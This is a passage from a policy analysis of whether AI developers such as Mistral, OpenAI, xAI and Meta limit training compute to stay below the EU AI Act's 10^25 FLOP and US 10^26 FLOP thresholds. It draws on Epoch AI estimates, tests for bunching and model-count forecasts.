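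xAI's choice is more revealing. In The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, the company says that it supports AI safety. It accepted the chapter that matters only above 10^25 and left out the two that apply to every provider. A company that was keeping its models small to avoid the safety duties would have had little use for that chapter.

The law still applies to Meta even though it refused to sign the code. A company that has not signed must explain to the AI Office how it complies by other means, for instance by comparing its own measures with those in the code. Meta has until August 2027 to do this for Llama 3.1 405B, which came out before the duties began. The European Commission warns that companies that have not signed may also receive more requests for information and for access to their models. Meta may well have refused because it dislikes the rules, but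 a company can refuse the code and still train models of any size.

### Notifications and the official list

The notifications companies send to the European Commission would be the best record of who has crossed the line. Companies submit them through a secure system called EU SEND, as the Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* explains, and the Commission keeps their contents confidential. Neither that page nor the Commission's FAQ names a company that has notified. The AI Office evidently has a working idea of who is covered, because it sent the additional questions on Article 55 to only some providers. It could have identified them from notifications, signatures or its own research.

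Article 52 requires the European Commission to publish a list of general-purpose models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. The list is missing from the Commission pages where one would expect it. The Commission's copy of Article 52 links only to the guidelines under "other resources", and the page that explains how providers submit notifications has no list either. A list could exist elsewhere, but a provider or journalist following the official guidance would not find one.

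Even a complete official list would provide little evidence about whether developers cap training compute below the line, because it would name only models that had crossed the line or that the Commission had designated. A model whose developer had stopped at 9 × 10^24 FLOP would normally not be on it.

### Whether the Act reached the training runs

To stay below the threshold, the four companies in the table would have had to cut most of a model's training compute. For Grok 3, the cut would have equaled about two and a half years of growth in the compute used for the largest training runs. Estimated compliance costs are far too low to justify that.

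The dates make these runs weaker evidence than their size suggests. All four models came out before the duties took effect in August 2025, though developers could already expect them. The threshold was public by the time Meta, OpenAI and xAI released their models, but Google announced Gemini 1.0 Ultra in the same month negotiators agreed on the Act. Companies may well take a rule more seriously once they can be fined for ignoring it, and any run planned in response to actual enforcement would be only a few months old.

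Quinn Emanuel's memo to companies does not mention training a smaller model to avoid the duties, though lawyers would have reason to mention this if their clients were considering it. The firm describes the duties as onerous and worries that rising compliance costs make developers less competitive when their models pass the threshold but are much smaller than the best-known ones. It tells companies to monitor their compute continuously, assess for themselves whether they must notify, and keep precise records. Mätzler's list of what the AI Office expects likewise consists of documents, a representative, and either the code or an equivalent.

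A company can do all of this work around a run of any size. Neither signing the code nor refusing it shows that a company cut a planned run. The simplest reading is that OpenAI, Google, xAI and Meta trained the models they wanted and then decided how to deal with the Commission. Anthropic, which also signed in full, fits the same pattern, though its signature alone doesn't show how large its runs are.

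The Commission may hold better evidence in its files. If a company notified it of a run at 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP and later finished at 9.8 × 10^24, there would be a record of the change. There would be no record of a company that planned from the start to stay below 10^25, because it would have had nothing to report.

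## Mistral and the effort to raise the European line

Mistral AI, a French company founded in 2023, had stronger reasons than any large American developer to keep a model below 10^25 FLOP. Because it is much smaller, compliance is likely to take a larger share of its budget. It also releases many of its models openly, and it would lose the Act's exemptions for open-source developers above the threshold. Yet at least one of its 2024 models probably exceeded the threshold. It is harder to tell whether its later models did, because the company has not published their training compute. Meanwhile, the French and German governments pressed the European Commission to raise the threshold.

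### The models of 2024

Epoch AI estimates that Mistral used 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train Mistral Large and 2.1 × 10^25 to train Mistral Large 2, and labels both figures "low-precision". It based the first estimate on the known cost of training and the prices of the cloud provider Scaleway. If Mistral paid less than those prices, it got more computing for the same money, and the true figure is higher. In 2024 Clark, also reasoning from cost, guessed that Mistral Large was above the European line.

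Epoch AI estimated Mistral Large 2's training compute from the model's benchmark scores, details of the training cluster, and what it knew about the earlier model. When Epoch tested the benchmark method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error of that size would put Mistral Large 2 between 9.5 × 10^24 and 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP. It was therefore probably over the European line, while Mistral Large could easily have been on either side.

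| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Stage of the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | February 2024 | about 1.1 × 10^25 | Two months after negotiators agreed on it |
| Mistral Large 2 | July 2024 | about 2.1 × 10^25 | Days before it entered into force |
| Mistral Medium 3 | May 2025 | Not published | Three months before the duties began |
| Mistral Large 3 | December 2025 | Not published | Four months after the duties began |
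| Mistral Medium 3.5 | April 2026 | Not published | Three months before fines became possible |

Mistral had probably planned the first of these runs before it knew the final text of the Act. If Epoch AI's estimate is right, using 9% less compute would have kept that run under the threshold. Mistral Large 2 came out more than seven months after the agreement, when the threshold was public. Staying under it would have required slightly less compute than the first run used, but Epoch AI estimates that Mistral used almost twice as much.

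The incentive to cap was still weak in 2024, though, because models released that year would not face the duties until August 2027.

That deadline may also cover a newer model. Mistral AI's *Mistral Medium 3.0*, a page of the company's legal documentation, lists Medium 3.5 as a version of the model Mistral released in May 2025. If both come from the same pretraining run, they count as one model, and Mistral has until the deadline to comply even if the model is above the line.

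### Mistral Large 3

Mistral Large 3 is the most interesting case because Mistral trained it from scratch and released it after the duties had begun. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 3.0* classifies it as a "General Purpose AI Model", without mentioning systemic risk. The company gives its Medium 3 models the same label. This suggests that Mistral places these models in the lower tier, but the label could also apply to a model that had crossed the line and then won an exemption, or the page may not distinguish between the tiers.

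Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025) gives the model's size as 675 billion parameters, with 41 billion active for each token, but does not give the number of training tokens. The European Open Source AI Index's *Mistral Large 3* also found no information about the pretraining data, and Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* quotes the company's general policy: "We do not communicate on our training datasets."

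One can still work out how many tokens it would have taken to reach the line:

10^25 ÷ (6 × 4.1 × 10^10) ≈ 4.1 × 10^13, or about 41 trillion tokens

Meta used 15.6 trillion for Llama 3.1 405B. With that amount of data, Mistral Large 3 would have needed only 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP.

The hardware allows a higher total. Mistral used 3,000 Nvidia H200 chips, which have about the same peak speed as the H100. At 40% utilisation, they would take about 96 days to reach 10^25 FLOP. A run of two to four months would total between 6 × 10^24 and 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, or up to twice that if Mistral used faster 8-bit arithmetic.

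Mistral Large 3 may have used less compute than its predecessor and stayed below the European threshold. Of Mistral's known models, it is the most plausible case of a run capped to stay under the threshold. But there are good reasons why Mistral might have trained the same model without any law. Its cluster was about a thirtieth the size of the one xAI used for Grok 3. Mistral had also switched to a mixture-of-experts design, which provides a large model's capacity with much less computation per token.

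The missing token count would help a great deal in judging whether Mistral sized its training run to stay under the European line. If Mistral trained on 20 trillion tokens, it used about 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly half of what it could have used without crossing the line. If it trained on 39 trillion, it used about 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP, which would look much more like a deliberate effort to stay under.

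### What Mistral said about thresholds

During the negotiations in November 2023, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, objected to regulating foundation models at all. In a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Mensch compared them to the programming language C, which nobody regulates just because criminals can write malware in it. He wanted governments to regulate how people use the technology and saw "nothing in their behaviour" that justified new rules for the models. He did not discuss compute or where to set a threshold.

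Mistral AI later published a policy playbook, *European AI*, in which it asks the EU to "define systemic-risk thresholds for general-purpose AI". The request is odd because the Act already has such a threshold. Mistral may want a different number or clearer criteria, but it does not propose a figure. The request appears in a long list of proposed changes to EU digital law, alongside shared document templates and a single portal for reporting incidents. The obstacles Mistral describes from its own experience are things like hiring, contracts and paperwork.

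Mistral's leaders are not known to have said that they limited a training run because of the threshold. Saying so would have helped the campaign for a higher threshold, but a company that markets itself as a frontier developer might not want to admit it.

Other companies' objections are a poor guide to what they trained. Google (2023) told EU policymakers in October 2023 that criteria based on compute, training data or user numbers were unsuitable. Two months later it announced Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which was trained with about five times the threshold amount of compute.

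### The campaign to move the line

The Act lets the Commission change the number without new legislation. According to the text on ai-act-law.eu, the Commission must amend the thresholds "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, taking account of better algorithms and more efficient hardware. It does so by delegated act, a type of secondary law that the Commission writes and that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object.

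In January 2025, France asked the European Commission to revise the threshold. *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges* (Bertuzzi and Comte, 2025) describes a government paper that called for a new threshold and new criteria by 2 August, when the duties would begin, and reports that the French economy ministry was trying to promote start-ups such as Mistral. Germany had joined France by July, and *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the two governments wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms. Mistral was the only European developer on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of 33 models above 10^25 FLOP, so it would have been the most obvious beneficiary.

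*Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an industry paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, proposed raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, ideally before the duties began. This would have kept Mistral below the threshold for years, since the cluster that trained Mistral Large 3 would need more than two and a half years to reach 10^26.

The same paper warned that if later modifications counted towards the total, companies might avoid small safety changes to stay below the line. The paper gives no example of a company that had done this, and the predicted change would affect post-training more than the size of the original run.

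Some experts wanted an update for a different reason. Bertuzzi reports that Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer worried about the risks of advanced AI, supported a new threshold and a way for companies to rebut the presumption. The independent experts who led the drafting of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the code of practice, made a similar case in July 2025. They had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers with the most advanced models, but estimates suggested that hundreds of models would exceed 10^25 within a few years. They suggested raising the threshold, making it quicker to contest, or adding measures of capability.

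In the same statement, these experts asked the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people, so they were not seeking lighter supervision of the leading developers. A year later, the unit that evaluates models still had only 36 people, which makes their concern about hundreds of models easy to understand.

### The Commission's review

The Commission accepted early on that the threshold would have to change, but not necessarily that it should go up. In the spring of 2025, its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said in Pinsent Masons' *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review* that many models were probably already above the threshold, which is a reason to raise it. He also said that DeepSeek had reached frontier capabilities with less compute, which is a reason to lower it. He said the Commission should adjust the threshold over time and supplement it with benchmarks.

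The Commission planned to brief member states on its update in September 2025. In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* reported that an internal note listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities. The note gave lower priority to the criteria for systemic risk, although an approach that relied less on compute would need them.

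Despite the review, the Commission had not committed to updating the threshold in April 2026, even though tens of models were expected to pass it in the following months (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). As of early December 2026, no delegated act changing the threshold is publicly known, so it appears to remain at 10^25, more than a year after the date France had asked for and four months after fines became possible.

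### The case for leaving it at 10^25

Whether the threshold should change depends on its purpose. If it is meant to identify the most advanced models of the day, it should rise as those models use more compute. Heim and Koessler recommend that regulators update compute thresholds as technology and markets change.

But if the worry is that a model could help someone do harm, such as make a biological weapon, then models trained with 10^25 operations become more dangerous each year as algorithms improve. A frontier model from 2024 does not become harmless because a company has since trained a better one. Society may adapt to a given level of capability, but it's hard to know how quickly.

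Raising the line to 10^26 would also have been a very large change. Of the 25 models for which Epoch AI's list gives a numerical estimate, only Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4 are above 10^26. GPT-4.5 and both Mistral models would have fallen below the line. The Commission could still have designated such models individually, but it would have had to find them and make the case itself.

Under the present rule, a company near the threshold has to argue that its model doesn't belong in the upper tier. This seems reasonable if the Commission answers quickly. Keeping the current threshold also spares companies from planning for one number and then having to comply with another. For a small developer, though, even a successful challenge requires time and legal fees.

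### Lobbying as an alternative to smaller runs

One interpretation of this history is that developers near the threshold tried to raise it rather than train smaller models to stay below it. That would make sense for a company like Mistral, because limiting training compute would weaken each new model, whereas a higher threshold would apply to all of them. A company that hopes for a higher threshold also has less reason to limit compute in the meantime, and from January 2025 Mistral could see that its own government was pushing for one.

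The idea that Mistral lobbied for a higher EU threshold instead of capping its training compute fits the evidence fairly well for 2024 and less well after that. Mistral Large 2 probably crossed the threshold, and Mistral later signed the whole code of practice, including the safety chapter. But the clearest demands for a higher threshold came from governments and from an industry paper that can't be tied to Mistral. In its own playbook, Mistral asks only for thresholds that the EU has defined. It is therefore safer to say that others lobbied in Mistral's interest.

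Mistral's investment plans give no sign of restraint either. Mistral AI's *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI* (2026) announces plans to build up to one gigawatt of computing capacity by 2030, enough for several hundred thousand chips. Much of this will go to running models for customers, so we can't infer the size of the next training run from it. But with ten times the chips it used for Mistral Large 3, Mistral would pass 10^25 in about ten days, and staying below the line would mean leaving most of its training capacity idle or using it for other work.

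A run that Mistral abandoned or cut short near 10^25, or an internal plan that set the number of tokens to stay under the threshold, would count strongly against the lobbying interpretation. No such run or plan is publicly known. The incentive to stay under the threshold has grown since the Commission's enforcement powers took effect in August 2026, so Mistral's next large model will be a better test than the ones it trained before the rules took effect.

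## How models are distributed around 10^25 and 10^26

Mistral and most other developers have not explained how they chose the size of their models. In a large enough group of models, bunching just below a compute threshold could still show that the threshold influenced those choices. Epoch AI has the best public data for checking this.

### The count in mid-2025

Epoch AI compiled its mid-2025 list of 33 models above 10^25 FLOP by searching recent releases from leading labs, the top scorers on benchmarks, and the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. It reviewed every recent release from seven companies with enough chips for very large training runs: Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia and ByteDance.

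To catch lesser-known developers, it also checked any model that scored at least as well as the weakest of three models known to be above 10^25 (GPT-4, Inflection-2 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra). For Chinese developers it used a lower cutoff and checked models that outscored ones known to be just under 10^25, such as Llama 3 70B. Each base model counts once, so the many fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 405B don't add to the total.

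Epoch AI labels nine of the 33 entries "high-precision", 14 "low-precision" and ten "speculative". Eight of the speculative entries have no compute figure at all. They include OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 and three video generators, and they are on the list because of how well they perform and how many chips their developers had. The other 25 models are distributed like this, with each row covering one doubling of compute:

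| Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Models |
|---|---|
| 1 to 2 × 10^25 | 9 |
| 2 to 4 × 10^25 | 10 |
| 4 to 8 × 10^25 | 4 |
| 8 × 10^25 to 1.6 × 10^26 | 1 (Claude Opus 4) |
| 1.6 to 3.2 × 10^26 | 0 |
| 3.2 to 6.4 × 10^26 | 1 (Grok 3) |

Epoch AI identified another 22 models that it thought were trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, but it could not confidently rule out that they were above the threshold. For some, the range of plausible values included 10^25, and for others there was too little information to make an estimate. If all 22 were above it, the total would be 55. These 22 are the most useful models to examine for capped runs, because a model whose developer had quietly stopped training at 9 × 10^24 FLOP would probably be among them.

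The labels allow for large errors. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, which describes its wider database, gives margins for a similar set of labels: "Confident" figures should be right to within a factor of 3, "Likely" ones to within 10 and "Speculative" ones to within 30. Anthropic said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. From that, Epoch AI estimated its training compute at between 1.1 × 10^25 and 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP, a range that runs from just above the European threshold to the American one.

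Revised compute estimates can also move models across a threshold. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) counted two public models above 10^26 in Epoch AI's April 2025 data. The mid-2025 table also has two, but one is Claude Opus 4, which came out in May, so Epoch AI had probably lowered its estimate for another model in the meantime.

### Why there is no good count for 2026

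No similarly detailed count for 2026 is publicly known for either threshold, mainly because developers disclose too little for outsiders to estimate training compute. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, found that half of the models in a chart of training compute lacked even a crude estimate, including almost every leading model of the past year. A low count for 2026 could therefore mean that developers trained fewer large models or that they published less about them.

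Epoch AI's summary of its findings names Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was probably larger. *Perché addestrare l'intelligenza artificiale richiede tanti calcoli e tanta energia* (Bhatia, 2026), an Italian translation of a New York Times article, puts it at nearly 10^27 operations. The article also says this is more than 50 million times the compute of OpenAI's first GPT model, which implies at least 9 × 10^26. According to *AI Loops 101 (Part 3)* (Parekh, 2026), the newspaper's figures rest on Epoch AI's estimates, so they are not independent evidence.

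OpenAI has not published a total, but Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported the company's statement that the model came from its largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 chips in Texas. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 H100s would need more than eight months to do 9 × 10^26 operations. Nvidia's next generation of chips is more than twice as fast and would need just under four months, so the estimate is plausible if OpenAI used those.

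If the figure for GPT-6 Astra is right, the compute used in the largest known training run only doubled between February 2025 (Grok 3) and September 2026. At the earlier growth rate of 4.6 times a year, it would have grown about tenfold. The legal thresholds do not explain this slowdown well, because Grok 3 was already well above both. A company that has passed 10^26 gains no exemption by stopping at 9 × 10^26 instead of 4 × 10^27. Companies may also have done larger runs that outsiders don't know about.

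### Looking for bunching

A well-known case of bunching comes from French labour law, which places extra duties on firms once they have 50 employees. Economists have found far more firms with 49 employees than with 50. A staff of 49 has no particular business advantage otherwise, so the most likely explanation is that some owners stopped hiring (or stopped reporting new hires) to avoid the duties.

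Applied to AI models, the same test would be whether unusually many runs fall at 8 or 9 × 10^24 FLOP and unusually few at 1.1 × 10^25. The mid-2025 table starts at the threshold, so it can't show whether runs cluster below it. It shows no gap just above the threshold, which would have suggested avoidance. Six of the 25 models with estimates are between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25, about twice as many as one would expect if the nine models in the lowest row were spread evenly over the doubling of compute that row covers.

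| Model and developer | Release | Estimate (FLOP) | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection-2 (Inflection AI, US) | November 2023 | 1.0 × 10^25 | The company's own figure |
| GLM-4 (Zhipu AI, China) | January 2024 | 1.2 × 10^25 | Parameters and data |
| Mistral Large (Mistral, France) | February 2024 | 1.1 × 10^25 | Training cost |
| Metabrain (Aramco, Saudi Arabia) | March 2024 | 1.1 × 10^25 | Parameters and data |
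| Inflection-2.5 (Inflection AI, US) | March 2024 | 1.0 × 10^25 | The company's comparison with GPT-4, adjusted upwards |
| Pangu Ultra (Huawei, China) | April 2025 | 1.1 × 10^25 | Parameters and data |

These developers would have had to cut their compute by between almost nothing and 17% to stay under the threshold. They would have given up the least by doing so, but according to these estimates, none of them did.

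But most of these developers had little reason to take the threshold into account. Inflection-2 came out a few weeks before negotiators agreed on the AI Act. The next four models came out within about three months after the agreement, so their developers had probably planned the training runs before the final text was known. Huawei is the only developer that certainly had time to consider the threshold.

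The Act also matters only to developers that offer a model in the EU. Mistral clearly did, but it probably planned its model too early to know about the threshold. Inflection's models ran its consumer chatbot, Pi, which may have been open to Europeans. Zhipu and Huawei developed their models mainly for Chinese customers. Huawei planned Pangu Ultra late enough that it could have known about the threshold, but it may never have intended to sell the model in Europe. Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, built Metabrain for its own business. It's hard to find a developer among the six that knew about the threshold, expected it to apply, and crossed it anyway.

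One of the six may not have crossed 10^25 FLOP. Inflection said that it trained Inflection-2.5 with 40% of GPT-4's compute, which would be 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP on Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Epoch AI raised the figure to 10^25 because Inflection-2.5 outperforms Inflection-2, and it assumed that the better model used at least as much compute. The assumption is reasonable, but it moves the model from just below the threshold to just above it, and a bunching test depends on telling those two positions apart.

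### Models known to be just below the line

A few models below 10^25 FLOP have fairly reliable compute figures. Epoch AI lists Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B at 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP and puts the reported compute for Movie Gen, Meta's video generator, slightly under 10^25. Both came out in autumn 2024, soon after the Act entered into force, so at first sight it looks as if their developers limited compute to stay under the threshold.

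Meta is unlikely to have capped its compute to stay under the threshold, though, since it had released Llama 3.1 405B at nearly four times the threshold only months before. Alibaba is harder to judge. Qwen2.5 72B used 2.6 times as much compute as Qwen2, for which Epoch AI gives 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP, so Alibaba was increasing its training compute quickly. It could have stopped below the threshold because of the EU law, or because it had used all the good data or chips it had set aside.

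The supply of chips limits Chinese developers in general. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a large Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, the Colossus 2 site in Tennessee. If the chips available to several Chinese companies allow runs of around 10^25 FLOP, their models will cluster near the European threshold even if the Act has no effect on their decisions.

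### How estimation errors hide a cluster

When a developer publishes too little to calculate training compute directly, Epoch AI often infers it from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits a curve relating compute to score using models with known compute, then reads off the compute that corresponds to the new model's score. The final estimate is the median across benchmarks. Nine of the 25 figures in the table come wholly or partly from this method, but none of the six just above the threshold do.

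Epoch AI tested the method by leaving out models with known compute one at a time and estimating each model's compute from the rest. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.0. With an average error, a run that stopped at 9 × 10^24 FLOP could appear in the database anywhere from about 4 × 10^24 to 2 × 10^25. With an error at the top of the range, it could appear anywhere from 1.8 × 10^24 to 4.5 × 10^25.

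The method has placed real models above 10^25 when their true compute was below it. When Epoch AI left out Qwen2.5 72B, the method estimated its compute at 1.5 × 10^25, almost twice the true value. It also estimated 2.0 × 10^25 for a Llama 3 model with a true value of 6.3 × 10^24.

Most of the published test results are too high, probably because training methods improve. A newer model gets a better score from the same compute, so it seems to have used more compute than it did. Epoch AI tried to correct for this by fitting its curves only to fairly efficient models, and it didn't apply the method to Gemini 2.0 Pro because the result would probably have been too high. The bias is a particular problem for the bunching test because a developer that wanted to stay under a threshold would try to make up for the lost compute with better methods, and benchmark scores are most likely to place that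 kind of model above the threshold.

### What a sound test would need

One can estimate roughly how much data would be enough. Suppose that developers who cap a run end up between 8 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. If models were as common below the line as they are in the first doubling above it, about three would fall in that range anyway:

9 models per doubling × log2(10 / 8) ≈ 2.9

Suppose a third of the nine developers between 1 and 2 × 10^25 had instead capped their training compute just below 10^25. The range below the threshold would then contain about six models instead of three. Chance alone would produce six or more in roughly 8% of cases, so even if every compute figure were exact, this would be at most weak evidence of capping.

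A researcher would need about 25 models that would otherwise have been between 1 and 2 × 10^25, instead of nine, to have an 80% chance of detecting capping on that scale with a 5% risk of a false alarm. If only one developer in nine capped, the researcher would need around 180. All of these models would have to have been planned after the threshold was known and meant for the EU market, which excludes most of the models in the mid-2025 table.

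The figures would also have to be accurate to within about 10%, because the range just below the threshold is only 20% wide. The 30% error that the European Commission accepts from companies would be too large. Errors of a factor of 2.2 make the test unworkable, because they would scatter three capped models among about 20 others. Developers could provide accurate enough figures by publishing parameter and token counts, as Meta did for Llama 3.1 405B.

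Almost no models are close enough to the American threshold of 10^26 to test its effect. The mid-2025 table has only one model between 6.4 × 10^25 and 4.6 × 10^26, Claude Opus 4, and Epoch AI thinks its true training compute is probably between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26.

### Forecasts as a picture of a world without the laws

Another way to look for an effect is to compare the number of models above a threshold with the number that earlier trends would have produced. Kumar and Manning made such a forecast in April 2025, using models from 2017 to 2023, nearly all trained before the AI Act's threshold was agreed. Although they did not intend it for this purpose, their forecast is therefore a rough estimate of how many large models there would be if the laws had no effect.

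Kumar and Manning first project the total computing capacity used for AI, which they expect to grow about 4.1 times a year. They assign 40% of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% after that. Then they divide this training compute among models of different sizes as developers had done in the past, when models within a factor of ten of the largest one took about 90%. The size of the largest run is the most uncertain part, and they let it vary between 5% and 50% of all training compute in a year. Their median forecasts, with 90% ranges in brackets, are:

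| By the end of | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18–27) | 0 |
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

The forecast for the EU's 10^25 threshold was accurate through mid-2025, the last date with a count. Epoch AI had found 24 models above the threshold by the end of 2024, close to the median forecast of 23. The count rose to 30 by April 2025 and 33 by mid-2025. According to Epoch AI, developers announced about two such models a month during 2024. At that pace, the count would have reached the median forecast of 45 at the end of 2025.

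There is no sign that developers avoided 10^25 before the duties began in August 2025. Developers would have more reason to avoid it since then, but no reliable count of models exists for that period.

The mid-2025 count is also less certain than the close match suggests. The 22 models that Epoch AI couldn't rule out are as many as the median forecast adds in all of 2025. The forecast also covers a different set of models from the one the EU regulates. Kumar and Manning point out that it includes models released only in China and may include video generators that don't count as general-purpose, but leaves out models that other companies have modified.

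### The missing models above 10^26

Forecasts of how many models would exceed the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP seem to have been too high. In May 2025 Epoch AI projected about ten notable models above that level by the start of 2026 and about 30 by the start of 2027. It combined trends in investment, chip performance and the length of training runs with the historical spread of model sizes. A conservative scenario gave ten models by 2027 and an aggressive one gave 80.

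The models with a public training-compute estimate above 10^26 FLOP are Grok 3, Claude Opus 4, Grok 4 and GPT-6 Astra. There may be a few more, but four is well below the number projected in even the conservative scenario, with less than a month left before the projection's date.

Much of the shortfall may come from missing data. Epoch AI based its projection on models whose compute it could estimate and assumed that their number would keep growing by 18% a year. Developers have since disclosed so little about model size and training data that compute can be estimated for almost none of the leading models, so a model trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP can go uncounted.

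Some of the shortfall is probably real, because leading developers have released flagship models that used less compute than the trend implied. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, and Anthropic has disclosed that it trained its 2026 Claude models with less than 10^26 FLOP. A forecaster in early 2025 would have expected both companies to add several models to the count.

Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* explains the pause in very large runs without mentioning any law. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, estimated that OpenAI had around 500,000 chips at the start of 2025 and that a pretraining run of 10^27 FLOP would need at least 200,000, and probably more. Such a run would have tied up about half of OpenAI's chips for three months, when the company also needed them to serve customers and run experiments. Developers had also found that extra post-training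 could bring similar gains for much less money.

These constraints better explain why companies were slow to reach 10^27 than why they would stay below 10^26, since a 10^26 run needs a tenth as many chips as a 10^27 run of the same length. The cheaper gains from post-training are a more convincing reason why some models ended up below 10^26. GPT-6 Astra, at nearly 10^27 in total, arrived about when one would expect if chips and money were the limiting factors, since You had expected no new pretraining run of 10^27 until 2027.

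Legal avoidance fits the dates less well, because the number of models above 10^26 should already have been growing quickly in 2025, and no American threshold was in force for most of that year. California's law might have influenced training runs that developers planned for 2026, but not models they had already released.

The forecast ranges are also too wide to reveal a moderate effect of the laws. Epoch AI states that it did not account for regulation, and Kumar and Manning mention only that the rules might make companies less willing to release models above the thresholds. Epoch AI expected 30 models above 10^26, with a range of 10 to 80, so the count would still be within that range if laws had kept half of those models below the threshold. At the European threshold of 10^25, laws would have to deter a third of the expected models to lower the count for the end of 2026 from Kumar and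 Manning's median of 77 to the bottom of their range.

Disclosing training compute would help more than better forecasting. Ritchie argues that companies already know the figures, because regulators require them to, and could publish them by the end of the day. Figures for models slightly below a threshold would be the most useful for detecting a legal effect, but developers don't have to notify the Commission about those models.

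## GPT-5, a flagship trained with less compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI's GPT-5 is the clearest known case of a flagship model that used less training compute than its predecessor. Each earlier whole-number generation of GPT used around 100 times as much training compute as the one before, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 that August. GPT-5 did better on many useful tasks, such as coding, although it very likely used less training compute in total.

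GPT-5's smaller training run is weak evidence that OpenAI backed away from the 10^26 threshold. No American law had such a threshold in force when GPT-5 came out, the model was still well above the European threshold, and OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to train it the way it did. A year later, with California's law in force, OpenAI released the model from its largest training run so far.

### How much compute the two models used

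OpenAI has not published the training compute of either model. Epoch AI's median estimate for GPT-5 is about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and it thinks the total was probably below 10^26. The estimate covers pretraining plus reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training reinforces what worked. Epoch AI did not know how much reinforcement learning OpenAI had done, so it allowed for anything from 10% to 200% of the pretraining compute:

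total = pretraining × (1 + r), with r between 0.1 and 2

A total of 5 × 10^25 FLOP could therefore mean 4.5 × 10^25 of pretraining and 0.5 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning, or 1.7 × 10^25 of pretraining and twice as much reinforcement learning. GPT-5 might even have passed 10^26 FLOP. If reinforcement learning used twice as much compute as pretraining, any pretraining run above 3.3 × 10^25 would have brought the total past 10^26. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model of 2024, used 3.8 × 10^25.

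The figures for GPT-4.5 disagree more. Epoch AI's table of large models lists it at 6.4 × 10^25, an estimate inferred from benchmark scores. In a separate analysis of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI explains that it has better evidence about the cluster and the length of the run than about the number of operations. It puts the cluster at 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips and the run at 90 to 165 days. At 40% utilisation, that gives:

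- Low: 40,000 chips for 90 days ≈ 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP
- High: 100,000 chips for 165 days ≈ 5.7 × 10^26 FLOP

To use only 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, OpenAI would have needed the smallest cluster, the shortest run and a utilisation of only about 21%. This is unlikely, but possible because OpenAI had to spread the run over several clusters, which tends to be less efficient.

Other outside estimates are closer to the hardware figures. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, by tmychow, assumes GPT-4.5 used ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4, or about 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP. *How to update if pre-training is dead*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, puts it at 100 to 200 times the compute of two Chinese models trained with about 3 × 10^24 FLOP each, or 3 to 6 × 10^26 FLOP.

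The estimates of GPT-4.5's training compute disagree less than they seem to, because an average-sized error in Epoch AI's benchmark method would be enough to raise the table's figure from 6.4 × 10^25 to 1.4 × 10^26. So GPT-4.5 probably exceeded the American threshold, although Epoch AI names Grok 3 as the first model in its data to do so. GPT-5 used about a fifth less compute than GPT-4.5 if the table is right, and about three-quarters less if GPT-4.5 used 2.1 × 10^26.

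### Why OpenAI trained a smaller model

Around September 2024, researchers found ways to get much more out of post-training by teaching models to reason through a problem before answering. Until then, developers had typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Epoch AI estimates that the new techniques let a developer cut pretraining compute roughly tenfold and get the same performance. In its illustration, a company could match a model that cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train by spending $20 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training. The tenfold estimate is rough and based on limited data, and the saving varies by benchmark.

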